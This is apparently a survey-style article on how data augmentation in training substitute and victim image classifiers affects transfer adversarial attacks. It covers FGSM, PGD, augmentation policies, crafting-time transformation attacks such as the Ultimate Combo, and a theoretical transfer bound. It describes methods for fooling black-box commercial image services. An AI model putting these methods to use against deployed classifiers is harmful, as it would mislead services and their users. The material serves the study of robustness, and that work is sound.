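# Data augmentation in training substitute and victim image models for adversarial attacks

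## Substitute models, victim models and the three places where augmentation enters

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled images, which they usually alter at random by mirroring them, cropping them, shifting their colours or blending two together. This is called data augmentation, and its main purpose is to improve accuracy on new images. It also affects security. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong class. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can find such a change using their own model, then try the altered image on the target. Both models have usually been trained on augmented images, and the choice of augmentation for either one affects how often the attack succeeds.

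Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, called the attacker's model the *substitute* and the classifier under attack the *victim*. Many other papers call them the "surrogate" and the "target".

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to images with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a network misclassify them. The exact condition appears in the work of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let a classifier $g$ give each class $k$ a score $g_k(x)$ and pick the class with the highest score, and suppose that it correctly puts the image $x$ in class $c$. Another image $z$ is then an adversarial example for $g$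 at $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z)\neq c,\qquad \|z-x\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad z\in[0,1]^n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the image (pixels times colour channels), and the last condition keeps each value between black and full brightness. The perturbation budget is $\epsilon$, and its meaning depends on the norm $p$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, which most of the literature uses, $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Under the $L_2$ norm, $\epsilon$ caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two scales are easy to confuse. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

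To find such an image, an attacker turns the machinery of training around. Training computes a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts the label $y$ for the image $x$, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The cheapest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

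$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the full budget $\epsilon$. In the original demonstration on GoogLeNet, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. This changed the network's classification of a panda from correct to "gibbon", with high confidence. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the picture.

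Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model. If a score is the sum of $n$ inputs times their weights, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then the sign attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with $n$ while the budget per pixel stays the same, so in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, many imperceptible changes add up to a large change in the score.

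A single step follows a straight line from the original image, and the loss of a deep network curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used settings on CIFAR-10 that later studies often copy: a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, steps of size 2, and a random starting point within the budget. Without the projection, seven such steps could take a value 14 levels away from the original. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under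 twenty. The last three figures are robust accuracies, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Because they vary with the attack and the number of steps, both are worth checking before comparing robustness figures from two papers.

That network came from adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made afresh against the current model. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers,

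$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its output. Standard training leaves the inner maximum out.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks when they use the gradients of the model they try to fool. Either can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong class. A white-box attack can fail even when adversarial images exist nearby. One cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients vanish or are misleading. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for new defences, guards against such failures by combining two self-adjusting versions of PGD with a different gradient attack and one that needs no gradients.

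### The transfer attack and what the attacker knows

The owner of a commercial image service does not release its model's weights, so an attacker cannot compute the victim model's gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task. Because the substitute's weights are available, the attacker can use FGSM, PGD or a similar algorithm to generate adversarial images for it, then submit those images to the victim.

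The last step is not guaranteed to work, but one of the surprising findings of Szegedy and colleagues was that it often does. They trained two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one with 100 units in each hidden layer and the other with 200. Adversarial images that always fooled the larger network also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network, so the shared mistakes came from the direction of the change, not its size. Transfer also depends on which model is the substitute and which is the victim, and swapping their roles can change the success rate threefold.

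The training of the substitute can matter as much as the attack algorithm. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD images crafted on different models, using the same perturbation budget each time. The victim classified 64.2% of the images correctly when they were crafted on an independently trained copy that had also undergone adversarial training, and 86.0% when they were crafted on a copy trained only on natural images, which is barely below its accuracy on clean images.

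Studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. These assumptions, called the threat model, determine how far a result applies outside the laboratory. The most generous threat model lets the attacker train the substitute on the victim's own training set. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) criticised this common choice as too ideal, because an attacker on a real service doesn't know the victim's training data, its architecture or any other detail of its training. The victim's augmentation policy is one of these unknown details.

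An attacker may instead have separate data for the same task. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. A relatively large share of the adversarial examples made for a model trained on one half also fooled models trained on the other. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow said that an attacker using separate data relies "somewhat on luck", whereas one who trains the substitute to mimic the victim can improve the odds with more effort.

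Mimicry requires query access, which lets the attacker send images to the victim and record its answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes little else. The attacker sees only the victim's top label for each image, without probabilities, and starts with a handful of images, such as ten of each digit. The victim's answers become the substitute's training labels, and Jacobian-based augmentation generates more images to send. Despite its name, this procedure is a way to choose queries and has little in common with flipping or cropping. Full probabilities would give the attacker more information per query than labels alone, so the form of the answer is also part of the threat model.

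### Counting a success

The transfer success rate is broadly the share of adversarial images crafted on the substitute that the victim misclassifies, but papers differ on the exact definition. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow defined transferability by the number of images on which the victim's prediction changes, whether or not its original prediction was right. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, used a stricter definition, counting an image as transferring only if both models classify the clean version correctly and both misclassify the altered one.

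The stricter count excludes errors that the attack did not cause. Suppose two victims are each tested on the same 1,000 images. The first classifies 900 clean images correctly, and the attack overturns 300 of those. The second classifies 960 correctly, and the attack overturns 320. Each loses a third of its correct answers. Yet if every misclassified image counts, and the images that were wrong from the start stay wrong, the rates are 40% and 36%, and the second victim looks more robust only because it is more accurate. Augmentation usually raises accuracy, so a study of augmented victims that skips this correction can mistake higher accuracy for robustness. The condition on the substitute serves a similar purpose, since a clean image that the substitute already misclassified reveals little about the attack.

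Commercial services complicate the count further because they return several labels with confidence scores and use a different label vocabulary from the attacker's. Mao and colleagues therefore reported two figures. The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial images for which the service's labels omit the correct class, and the matching rate is the share for which they include the wrong class that the substitute predicted. An image can count toward both rates, only one or neither.

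### The individual augmentations

Most augmentations change the image but keep its label. A horizontal flip mirrors the image, and a random crop cuts out a window at a random position, often with some rescaling. Both are so common that papers tend to include them in the baseline. Mądry and colleagues, for example, used both for their CIFAR-10 networks, including the one trained on natural images. "Standard training" in a table therefore means training without adversarial examples, but usually with augmentation.

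Colour jitter randomly varies properties such as brightness, contrast and saturation. Mao and colleagues combined it with horizontal flips, vertical flips, rotations, perspective changes and affine distortions (shifts, scalings and shears). They applied each of the six independently with probability 0.5, so on average one image in 64 reaches the network unaltered. Automated policies such as AutoAugment and RandAugment also combine such simple operations, but differ in how they choose them.

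Cutout blanks out a random region of the image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues controlled its strength on CIFAR-10 by varying the region's maximum side length from 8 to 24 pixels. The region covers at most a sixteenth of the image at 8 pixels and can cover more than half at 24. AugMix sends copies of an image through several short random chains of transformations, then blends the results with each other and with the original. All the blended versions come from the same image, and the label doesn't change. AugMix also adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the different versions disagree.

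Mixup does combine different images, and it combines their labels too. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and train on

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j .$$

The labels are one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha=1$, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, nearly all draws fall close to 0 or 1, so training hardly differs from training on the original images.

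Suppose $x_i$ shows a cat, $x_j$ shows a truck, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the truck picture becomes $0.7\times200+0.3\times100=170$. The label becomes 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for truck and 0 for the other eight classes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that gives cat a probability of 0.7 and truck 0.3 has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible for this image. A network that gives cat 0.99 and truck 0.01 has a loss of about 1.39. Mixup thus penalises confidence on blended images and pushes the network towards predictions that change gradually between one training image and the next. It also improves accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used it to reduce the test error of a common network, PreAct ResNet-18, from 5.6% to 4.2%. A careful count of attack successes has to allow for this kind of difference.

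CutMix mixes by area. Yun and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cut a rectangle out of one image and fill the hole with the corresponding part of another:

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B .$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where image $A$ stays visible and 0 inside the rectangle, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rectangle covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the picture, and the label weights each class by the visible area of its image. If a 16 by 16 pixel square from a truck photograph replaces part of a 32 by 32 cat photograph, the label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 truck. Each pixel comes from a single photograph, whereas Mixup blends the two photographs at every pixel.

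Label smoothing softens the label without changing the image. The correct class gets $1-p$, and the other $m-1$ classes share $p$ equally. With ten classes and $p=0.1$, the correct class gets 0.9 and each of the others gets about 0.011. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count it as an augmentation because, like Mixup and CutMix, it changes the label distribution the network learns from.

Adversarial training also feeds altered images to the network, so one could call it augmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished the two by purpose. Ordinary augmentation uses changes that the designer expects in real images, such as a shift to one side, while adversarial training uses changes that hardly ever occur naturally and that expose the current model's errors.

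### Three places for the same transformation

Augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, can enter a transfer attack at three points. The attacker may flip images while training the substitute. The victim's developer may flip images while training the victim, probably to improve accuracy rather than to resist attacks. The attacker may also flip the adversarial image while crafting it, when the substitute's weights are fixed. In that last case, PGD computes its gradient on a randomly transformed copy of the current image, $\nabla_x L(\theta,T(x^t),y)$, with a new transformation $T$ at each step. The aim is a perturbation that still works when the image is shifted or rescaled and is less specific to one network.

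Augmentation in the substitute's training changes the gradients that the attack follows, while augmentation in the victim's training changes the decision boundaries that the adversarial image has to cross. Transformations applied while crafting the image change the path of the search but neither model. A result from one of these places may therefore not hold for another, and the effect can even reverse. Crafting-time transformations tend to increase transfer, which is why attack designers use them, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that augmentation in the substitute's training generally reduced it. Their main experiments used victims trained without the augmentations under study. Augmenting both models may have a different effect, because the similarity between their gradients depends on how each was trained.

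Researchers began studying how to train substitutes rather late. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested which kinds of model misclassify the same adversarial images. They trained five models of each kind on disjoint sets of 10,000 MNIST digits and measured transfer within each kind. More than 94% of adversarial images transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% between deep networks. They then measured transfer between kinds and found that decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the images crafted on other types of model. They kept the training recipe fixed throughout. Much of the later work improved the crafting algorithm and left the substitute unchanged.

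In 2022, Mao and colleagues compared substitutes trained on raw, augmented and adversarial images in attacks on four cloud services. A year later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed that the field still had no agreed way to build a good substitute. They started from the puzzling earlier result that substitutes adversarially trained with a very small perturbation budget transfer better than standard ones, while those trained with a large budget do not. They then trained substitutes with Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing, each at five strengths.

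## How automated augmentation policies are chosen, and how small the search can be

An augmentation policy sets which transformations to apply to an image classifier's training data, how often and how strongly. For years developers chose policies by hand for each dataset. Mirroring, for example, helps with photographs of animals but not with handwritten digits. Automated methods instead search a set of candidate policies (the search space) and rank them by a score. Between 2018 and 2021 researchers shrank the search space from about $10^{32}$ policies to a single one with almost no loss of accuracy. The score hardly changed over that time, though the score matters more for security than the size of the search space.

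### AutoAugment

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) builds policies from sub-policies. Each sub-policy is an ordered pair of image operations, and each operation has a probability of being applied and a magnitude (strength). One sub-policy found by the search on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, shears the image sideways with probability 0.9 and magnitude 7 out of 10, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. An image assigned to this sub-policy undergoes both changes 72% of the time, the shear alone 18%, the inversion alone 8% and neither 2%. Training draws one sub-policy at random each time it loads an image, so the same photograph can look different from one pass to the next.

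The size of the search space follows from the number of options. There are 16 operations. Fourteen come from a standard Python imaging library and include shears, shifts, rotation and changes to colour, contrast and sharpness. The other two are Cutout and SamplePairing, which blends in a second image but keeps the first one's label. With 10 possible magnitudes and 11 possible probabilities, each operation has $16\times10\times11=1{,}760$ settings, and a pair has about 3.1 million. A policy contains five pairs, which gives

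$$(16\times10\times11)^{2\times5}=1760^{10}\approx2.9\times10^{32}.$$

This count is somewhat too high, because reordering the five sub-policies doesn't change the policy, and magnitude has no effect on some operations, such as inversion. Dividing by the 120 possible orders still leaves more than $10^{30}$ policies, far too many to test one by one.

Cubuk and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. A recurrent neural network, the controller, generates a policy by choosing an operation, a probability and a magnitude for each of the ten slots, 30 choices in all. A small classifier then trains from scratch with that policy, and its accuracy on held-out images becomes the controller's reward. The controller sampled about 15,000 policies per dataset. To reduce computation, the CIFAR-10 search trained the small classifier on only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images, but it still took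 5,000 GPU hours. The search for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, took 15,000 GPU hours. The final policy combines the five best policies, giving 25 sub-policies.

The CIFAR-10 policy consists mostly of colour changes and almost never inverts an image, while the house-number policy often inverts and shears, since a digit remains readable either way. On CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large network, had a test error of 3.9% with flips and crops, 3.1% with Cutout added, and 2.6% with the AutoAugment policy added as well. Cubuk and colleagues also trained the network with 20 random policies from the same space, and the average error was 3.1%. If these runs kept the final Cutout step, as the main experiments did, the random policies did not improve on Cutout alone, and the search reduced the error by about half a percentage point.

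### RandAugment: two numbers and a coarse grid

A search on a small network and a small dataset is useful only if its result carries over to the full task. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) showed in *RandAugment* that the best augmentation strength does not carry over. On CIFAR-10, it rose steadily with the width of the network and the number of training images, so a policy tuned on the reduced task has the wrong strength for the full one. They wanted to tune on the full task instead, which required a very small search.

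RandAugment keeps 14 operations: AutoAugment's list without inversion, Cutout and SamplePairing, plus an identity operation that leaves the image alone. Only two numbers remain to be chosen, the number of operations $N$ and a magnitude $M$ that all operations share. For every training image, the algorithm

1. draws $N$ operations at random, each of the 14 being equally likely every time, and
2. applies them in the order drawn, all at magnitude $M$.

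With $N=2$ there are $14^2=196$ possible sequences, and with $N=3$ there are 2,744. Training samples these sequences at random, so the search covers only the pair $(N,M)$.

For example, the algorithm might augment a photograph of a cat with $N=2$ and $M=9$, the best setting for ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, on ImageNet. After the usual random crop and flip, it might draw rotation and then contrast, which has a 1 in 196 chance. The magnitude scale is linear, and 10 is the strongest setting. Rotation has a maximum of 30 degrees, so the cat turns by 27 degrees in a random direction. The contrast factor runs from 0.1 to 1.9, so it becomes $0.1+0.9\times1.8=1.72$. This factor multiplies each pixel's distance from the image's mean brightness. If the mean is 120, a pixel of 150 rises to about 172 and a pixel of 90 falls to about 68. The label is still "cat". On the next pass, the same photograph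 might get a shear and the identity operation instead.

A small grid is enough because accuracy depends only weakly on the details that RandAugment leaves untuned. When Cubuk and colleagues tuned the magnitude of rotation separately from the others, accuracy rose by at most 0.19 percentage points. Doing the same for sideways shifts gained at most 0.07 points, and varying $M$ during training, either randomly or by raising it over time, gained at most 0.1. A few values of $M$ were enough to get close to the best accuracy, and $N$ needed little tuning. They give the search space a nominal size of about 100 policies, but the grids they used were smaller. For CIFAR-10 they fixed $N$ at 3 and tried five magnitudes. For house numbers they tried four magnitudes, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet they tried six magnitudes and three values of $N$, which makes at most 18 combinations.

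### Methods with no search at all

Each setting on the grid still requires a full training run. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removes the grid as well. For each image, it draws one operation and one integer strength from 0 to 30, both uniformly at random, and applies the operation at that strength. With 14 operations, there are 434 combinations of operation and strength, and nothing to tune. TrivialAugment isn't a special case of RandAugment, because RandAugment uses the same strength for every image.

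On CIFAR-10, Müller and Hutter trained a smaller network, Wide-ResNet-40-2, with each of 90 RandAugment settings and then retrained it with the best one. RandAugment reached 96.42% accuracy after these 91 training runs, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% in one run. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.09 points.

The table shows published accuracies before and after adding each method. The CIFAR-10 figures are for Wide-ResNet-28-10 and the ImageNet figures for ResNet-50.

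| Method | Policies in the search space | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | $2.9\times10^{32}$ | 96.1 → 97.4 | 76.3 → 77.6 |
| RandAugment | about 100 | 96.1 → 97.3 | 76.3 → 77.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 97.0 → 97.5 | 77.2 → 78.1 |

The rows start from different figures because their baselines differ. Müller and Hutter normally applied Cutout when training on CIFAR-10, which probably explains most of their higher starting figure. Comparing gains across rows would therefore make TrivialAugment look worse than it is.

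Even without a search, someone has to choose the list of operations and how strong each can be. When Müller and Hutter added blurring, smoothing, and horizontal and vertical flips to AutoAugment's list, TrivialAugment's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from about 97.5% to 97.2%. Their "wide" list allows rotations of up to 135 degrees, compared with 30 in RandAugment.

More recent methods adapt the strength during training. Xiao, Yu and Yu (2025), in *Sample-aware RandAugment*, split each batch in two. The first half gets random operations at random strengths, and the network updates its weights on it. The updated network then classifies the original images in the second half, and its answer for each image sets the strength $m$ of that image's augmentation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

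$$m=\cos(p,l)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{a}{\log c}.$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $l$ is the one-hot label, $c$ is the number of classes and $a$ is a constant. If $\gamma=1$ and the network gives a picture of a cat 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for truck, $m$ is about 0.99 and a rotation would be almost the full 30 degrees. If it gives cat 0.3 and truck 0.7, $m$ is about 0.39 and the rotation is about 12 degrees. Easy images are therefore distorted more than hard ones. With this method, ResNet-50 reached 78.31% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.24 points above the previous best method without a search.

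Differences this small depend on the training setup. *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common way of training Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 can mask differences between augmentation methods. Its method adjusts the strength of each operation during training according to how much that operation lowers accuracy on validation images.

### Accuracy is the only score

AutoAugment and RandAugment both choose a policy by solving

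$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathrm{Acc}\big(\theta_\pi;D_{\text{val}}\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the search space, $\theta_\pi$ are the weights of a network trained with policy $\pi$, and $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of held-out clean images. AutoAugment approaches the maximum with a controller and RandAugment with a grid. No adversarial image enters the calculation, and neither does a second model. If two policies give the same accuracy, the search treats them as equal, even if one of the resulting networks is twice as easy to fool or makes a much better substitute. This can easily happen in practice. On ImageNet, AutoAugment and RandAugment give ResNet-50 the same 77.6% accuracy with very different mixtures of images.

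Other methods change how the search works but keep its purpose. Müller and Hutter describe Fast AutoAugment as searching for transformations whose outputs a network trained on unaltered images can still classify correctly. Adversarial AutoAugment instead rewards policies that lower accuracy on training images, so the augmentation gets harder as training goes on. Despite the name, its policies consist of ordinary image operations, and the goal is still higher accuracy on clean test images. TrivialAugment has no score to maximise, but it was also judged by clean accuracy.

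Any effect of these policies on transfer or robustness is therefore a side effect, and they could raise or lower either one. Cubuk and colleagues noted that earlier learned policies had made networks more robust to common image corruptions, but they left open how RandAugment itself affects robustness. Resistance to corruptions such as noise is weak evidence of resistance to adversarial images, because an attacker tailors the change to the model.

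With a small search space, selecting policies by a different score would take little compute. A developer could train five networks at five magnitudes, attack each one and keep the most robust. An attacker could train five substitutes and keep the one whose images best fool a set of stand-in victims. AROID, a method for adversarial training, learns its augmentation policy to improve robustness. The searches for transfer described below look for the best transformations to apply while crafting the image, and leave the substitute's training unchanged.

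### The Ultimate Combo

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, collected 46 augmentations that developers normally use in training, including colour changes, blurs, Cutout, CutMix, artificial fog and AutoAugment itself. They tested how well each one helps an attack when applied at crafting time. At every step, the attack makes $m$ transformed copies $D_i(x^t)$ of the current image, averages the substitute's gradients over them, and adds the result to a running total:

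$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(\theta,D_i(x^t),y\big),\qquad g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\bar g_{t+1}}{\|\bar g_{t+1}\|_1}.$$

The image then moves in the direction of $\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$, with the same projection as in PGD. The momentum term $\mu g_t$ keeps the attack from changing direction abruptly.

Earlier attacks chained their transformations, applying each to the output of the one before. Yun and colleagues instead applied most of them separately to the same image and pooled the gradients. For one set of augmentations, the average transfer success rate was 88.9% with separate copies and 26.1% with chaining. Chaining probably did worse because long chains distort the image so much that the substitute often cannot recognise it, which makes its gradients a poor guide for the attack. The substitute classified only 21.0% of the chained images correctly, compared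 with 82.4% of the separate copies.

They began by adding single augmentations to DST, a standard combination of random resizing, pixel scaling and shifting. The substitute was Inception-v3, an older ImageNet network, and the victims were 11 other ImageNet models. DST alone had an average success rate of 81.8%. Adding AutoAugment, a policy that had taken thousands of GPU hours to find, raised this to 82.9%, while converting the image to greyscale raised it to 87.0%. This is consistent with AutoAugment having been selected for accuracy. However, the test used augmentations only to craft adversarial examples, so it doesn't show how AutoAugment would affect a substitute's training.

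Yun and colleagues tested all $2^7=128$ combinations of seven components: greyscale, Cutout, sharpening, AutoAugment, DST, Admix (which adds a faint copy of another image) and a style transfer that repaints the image to look like a Picasso self-portrait. The best combination used everything except the style transfer. Adding a component usually raised the success rate or left it unchanged, though style transfer and sharpening occasionally lowered it.

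Adding DST and Admix to the 46 augmentations gives 48 components and $2^{48}$, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$, combinations. A genetic search started with random combinations, favoured those with the highest transfer success rates, mixed them in pairs and occasionally added or dropped a component. Each component had a 55% chance of being in a starting combination, because the exhaustive search had shown that using more components is usually better. The genetic search selected a combination of 33 components, including DST, Admix, AutoAugment, Cutout, CutMix, rotation, colour jitter, JPEG compression, several blurs, fog, frost and rain.

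It's doubtful that these particular 33 are special. The search used populations of 20 and ran for two generations, so it tried only a few dozen combinations. The same settings had found nearly the best result in the small space, but that space had only 128 combinations. The list also doesn't match the results of testing augmentations one at a time. It leaves out greyscale, the best individual addition to DST, and includes CutMix, which on its own had cut DST's success rate from 81.8% to 54.0%. A more cautious reading is that averaging over many varied copies helps, and that the exact list matters less. That would also explain why a random sample of 30 copies worked roughly as well as the full attack's 165 copies per step, while taking under 6 seconds per image instead of about 40.

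In the main ImageNet test, with a budget of 16/255 and results averaged over several substitutes, the success rates were as follows.

| Attack | Victims with standard training (%) | Victims with adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Winner of the exhaustive search | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Winner of the genetic search | 92.6 | 91.8 |

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the selected combinations work, because they were chosen and evaluated on the same pool of ImageNet models. CIFAR-10 is a fairer test, since the search never used that dataset. The victim there was a group of networks trained specifically to resist transferred attacks. With a perturbation budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 33-part combination fooled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the best earlier attack.

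### Learned transformations and the 2026 benchmark

The Ultimate Combo search uses a set of stand-in victims to score each combination. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Lu, Liu and He, 2023) uses a score that requires only the substitute. Its search looks for sub-policies that make the substitute more likely to classify transformed images as the target class, while keeping those images statistically close to the originals. It adjusts the sub-policies' probabilities and magnitudes by gradient descent, which is much faster than training thousands of classifiers.

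Lu and colleagues allowed only geometric operations: shears, shifts, rotation and flips. In a preliminary test with ResNet-50 as the substitute, a standard attack made Inception-v3 predict the target class 9.7% of the time. A policy of colour operations raised this to 15.0% and a geometric one to 59.5%. On two other victims, colour operations lowered the success rate. In the Ultimate Combo study, however, the best single addition was greyscale, a colour operation, so the most useful transformations seem to depend on the attacker's goal and the rest of the attack. With DenseNet-121 as the substitute, the final method's success rate averaged about 60% on nine other convolutional networks, compared with 53% for the best competing method.

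Learning to Transform (L2T) learns a new combination of transformations at every step of the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 18 other transformation-based attacks. All of them used ResNet-50 as the substitute, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and were tested against the same 13 models and defences. L2T came second, with an average success rate of 76.4%. An attack that warps the image elastically reached 74.4%, and one that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image reached 74.0%, so learning the combination brought only a small advantage over good fixed designs. OPS, which combines transformation operators with random perturbations, came first with 91.2%. These averages include the substitute, which nearly every attack fools. Without it, L2T falls to about 74.5% and OPS to about 90.4%.

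Victims with adversarial training were harder to fool. Against the one in the benchmark, L2T succeeded 48.6% of the time and OPS 60.9%. These figures may overstate the attacks' effect, because the benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success. The weakest attacks all scored about 40% on this victim, which suggests that it misclassifies many of the images without any attack.

Wang and colleagues also found that several newer transformation attacks did worse than an older one based on random resizing, and they blamed earlier papers for comparing against weak or unsuitable baselines. Their comparison doesn't include the Ultimate Combo, whose 92.6% comes from different substitutes and victims and so can't be ranked against the results for L2T or OPS.

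## Theory: why augmentation in training should change transfer and robustness

Augmentation in training changes a network's weights and therefore its loss gradients. The success of a transfer attack depends on whether the substitute's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the victim's, and on how quickly each gradient changes as the attack moves away from the original image. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on transfer that involves both properties, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues adapted it to study how an attacker should train a substitute. Other theories address the victim. None of these theories predicts a success rate, but together they suggest why an augmentation might weaken a substitute but protect a victim.

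### Gradient similarity and smoothness

Let $F$ be the substitute and $G$ the victim, with losses $\ell_F(x,y)$ and $\ell_G(x,y)$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Their gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

$S$ is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For a very small step along the substitute's gradient, the victim's loss changes by $S$ times the increase that a white-box attack would produce with a step of the same length.

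Smoothness is how little the gradient changes near an image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measure it with the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves upwards most sharply:

$$\sigma_F=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\ell_F(x,y)\big)\big].$$

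A smaller value means a smoother model. The bound uses $\bar\sigma_F$, the largest value over all images, instead of the average.

Yang and colleagues defined smoothness by a single constant $\beta$, which limits how fast the gradient can change between any two possible inputs, including pure noise. The newer definition, $\bar\sigma_F$, is much easier to measure, but it leaves a gap in the proof because it covers only natural images, and the proof needs the curvature along the whole path from the original image to the altered one. Strictly, the bound holds with $\beta$, or with a $\bar\sigma$ that also covers those paths.

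### The lower bound, term by term

Suppose the attack changes each image by $\delta$, with a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$. Under the strict count, in which both models classify the clean image correctly and misclassify the altered one, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}} .$$

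The fooling probability, $1-\alpha$, is the share of crafted images that fool the substitute. The natural errors $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the shares of clean images that each model misclassifies. They lower the bound directly because misclassified images cannot count as transfers. $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image.

The remaining quantities, $c_F$ and $c_G$, measure how far an image has to move before a model changes its answer:

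$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{m_F-\ell_F(x,y)-\bar\sigma_F\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2},\qquad c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{m_G-\ell_G(x,y)+\bar\sigma_G\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

Here $m_F$ is the substitute's lowest loss on the altered image across the wrong classes, and $m_G$ is the same for the victim. An altered image that fools the substitute must have moved at least $c_F$ along the substitute's gradient, and moving at least $c_G$ along the victim's gradient is enough to fool the victim.

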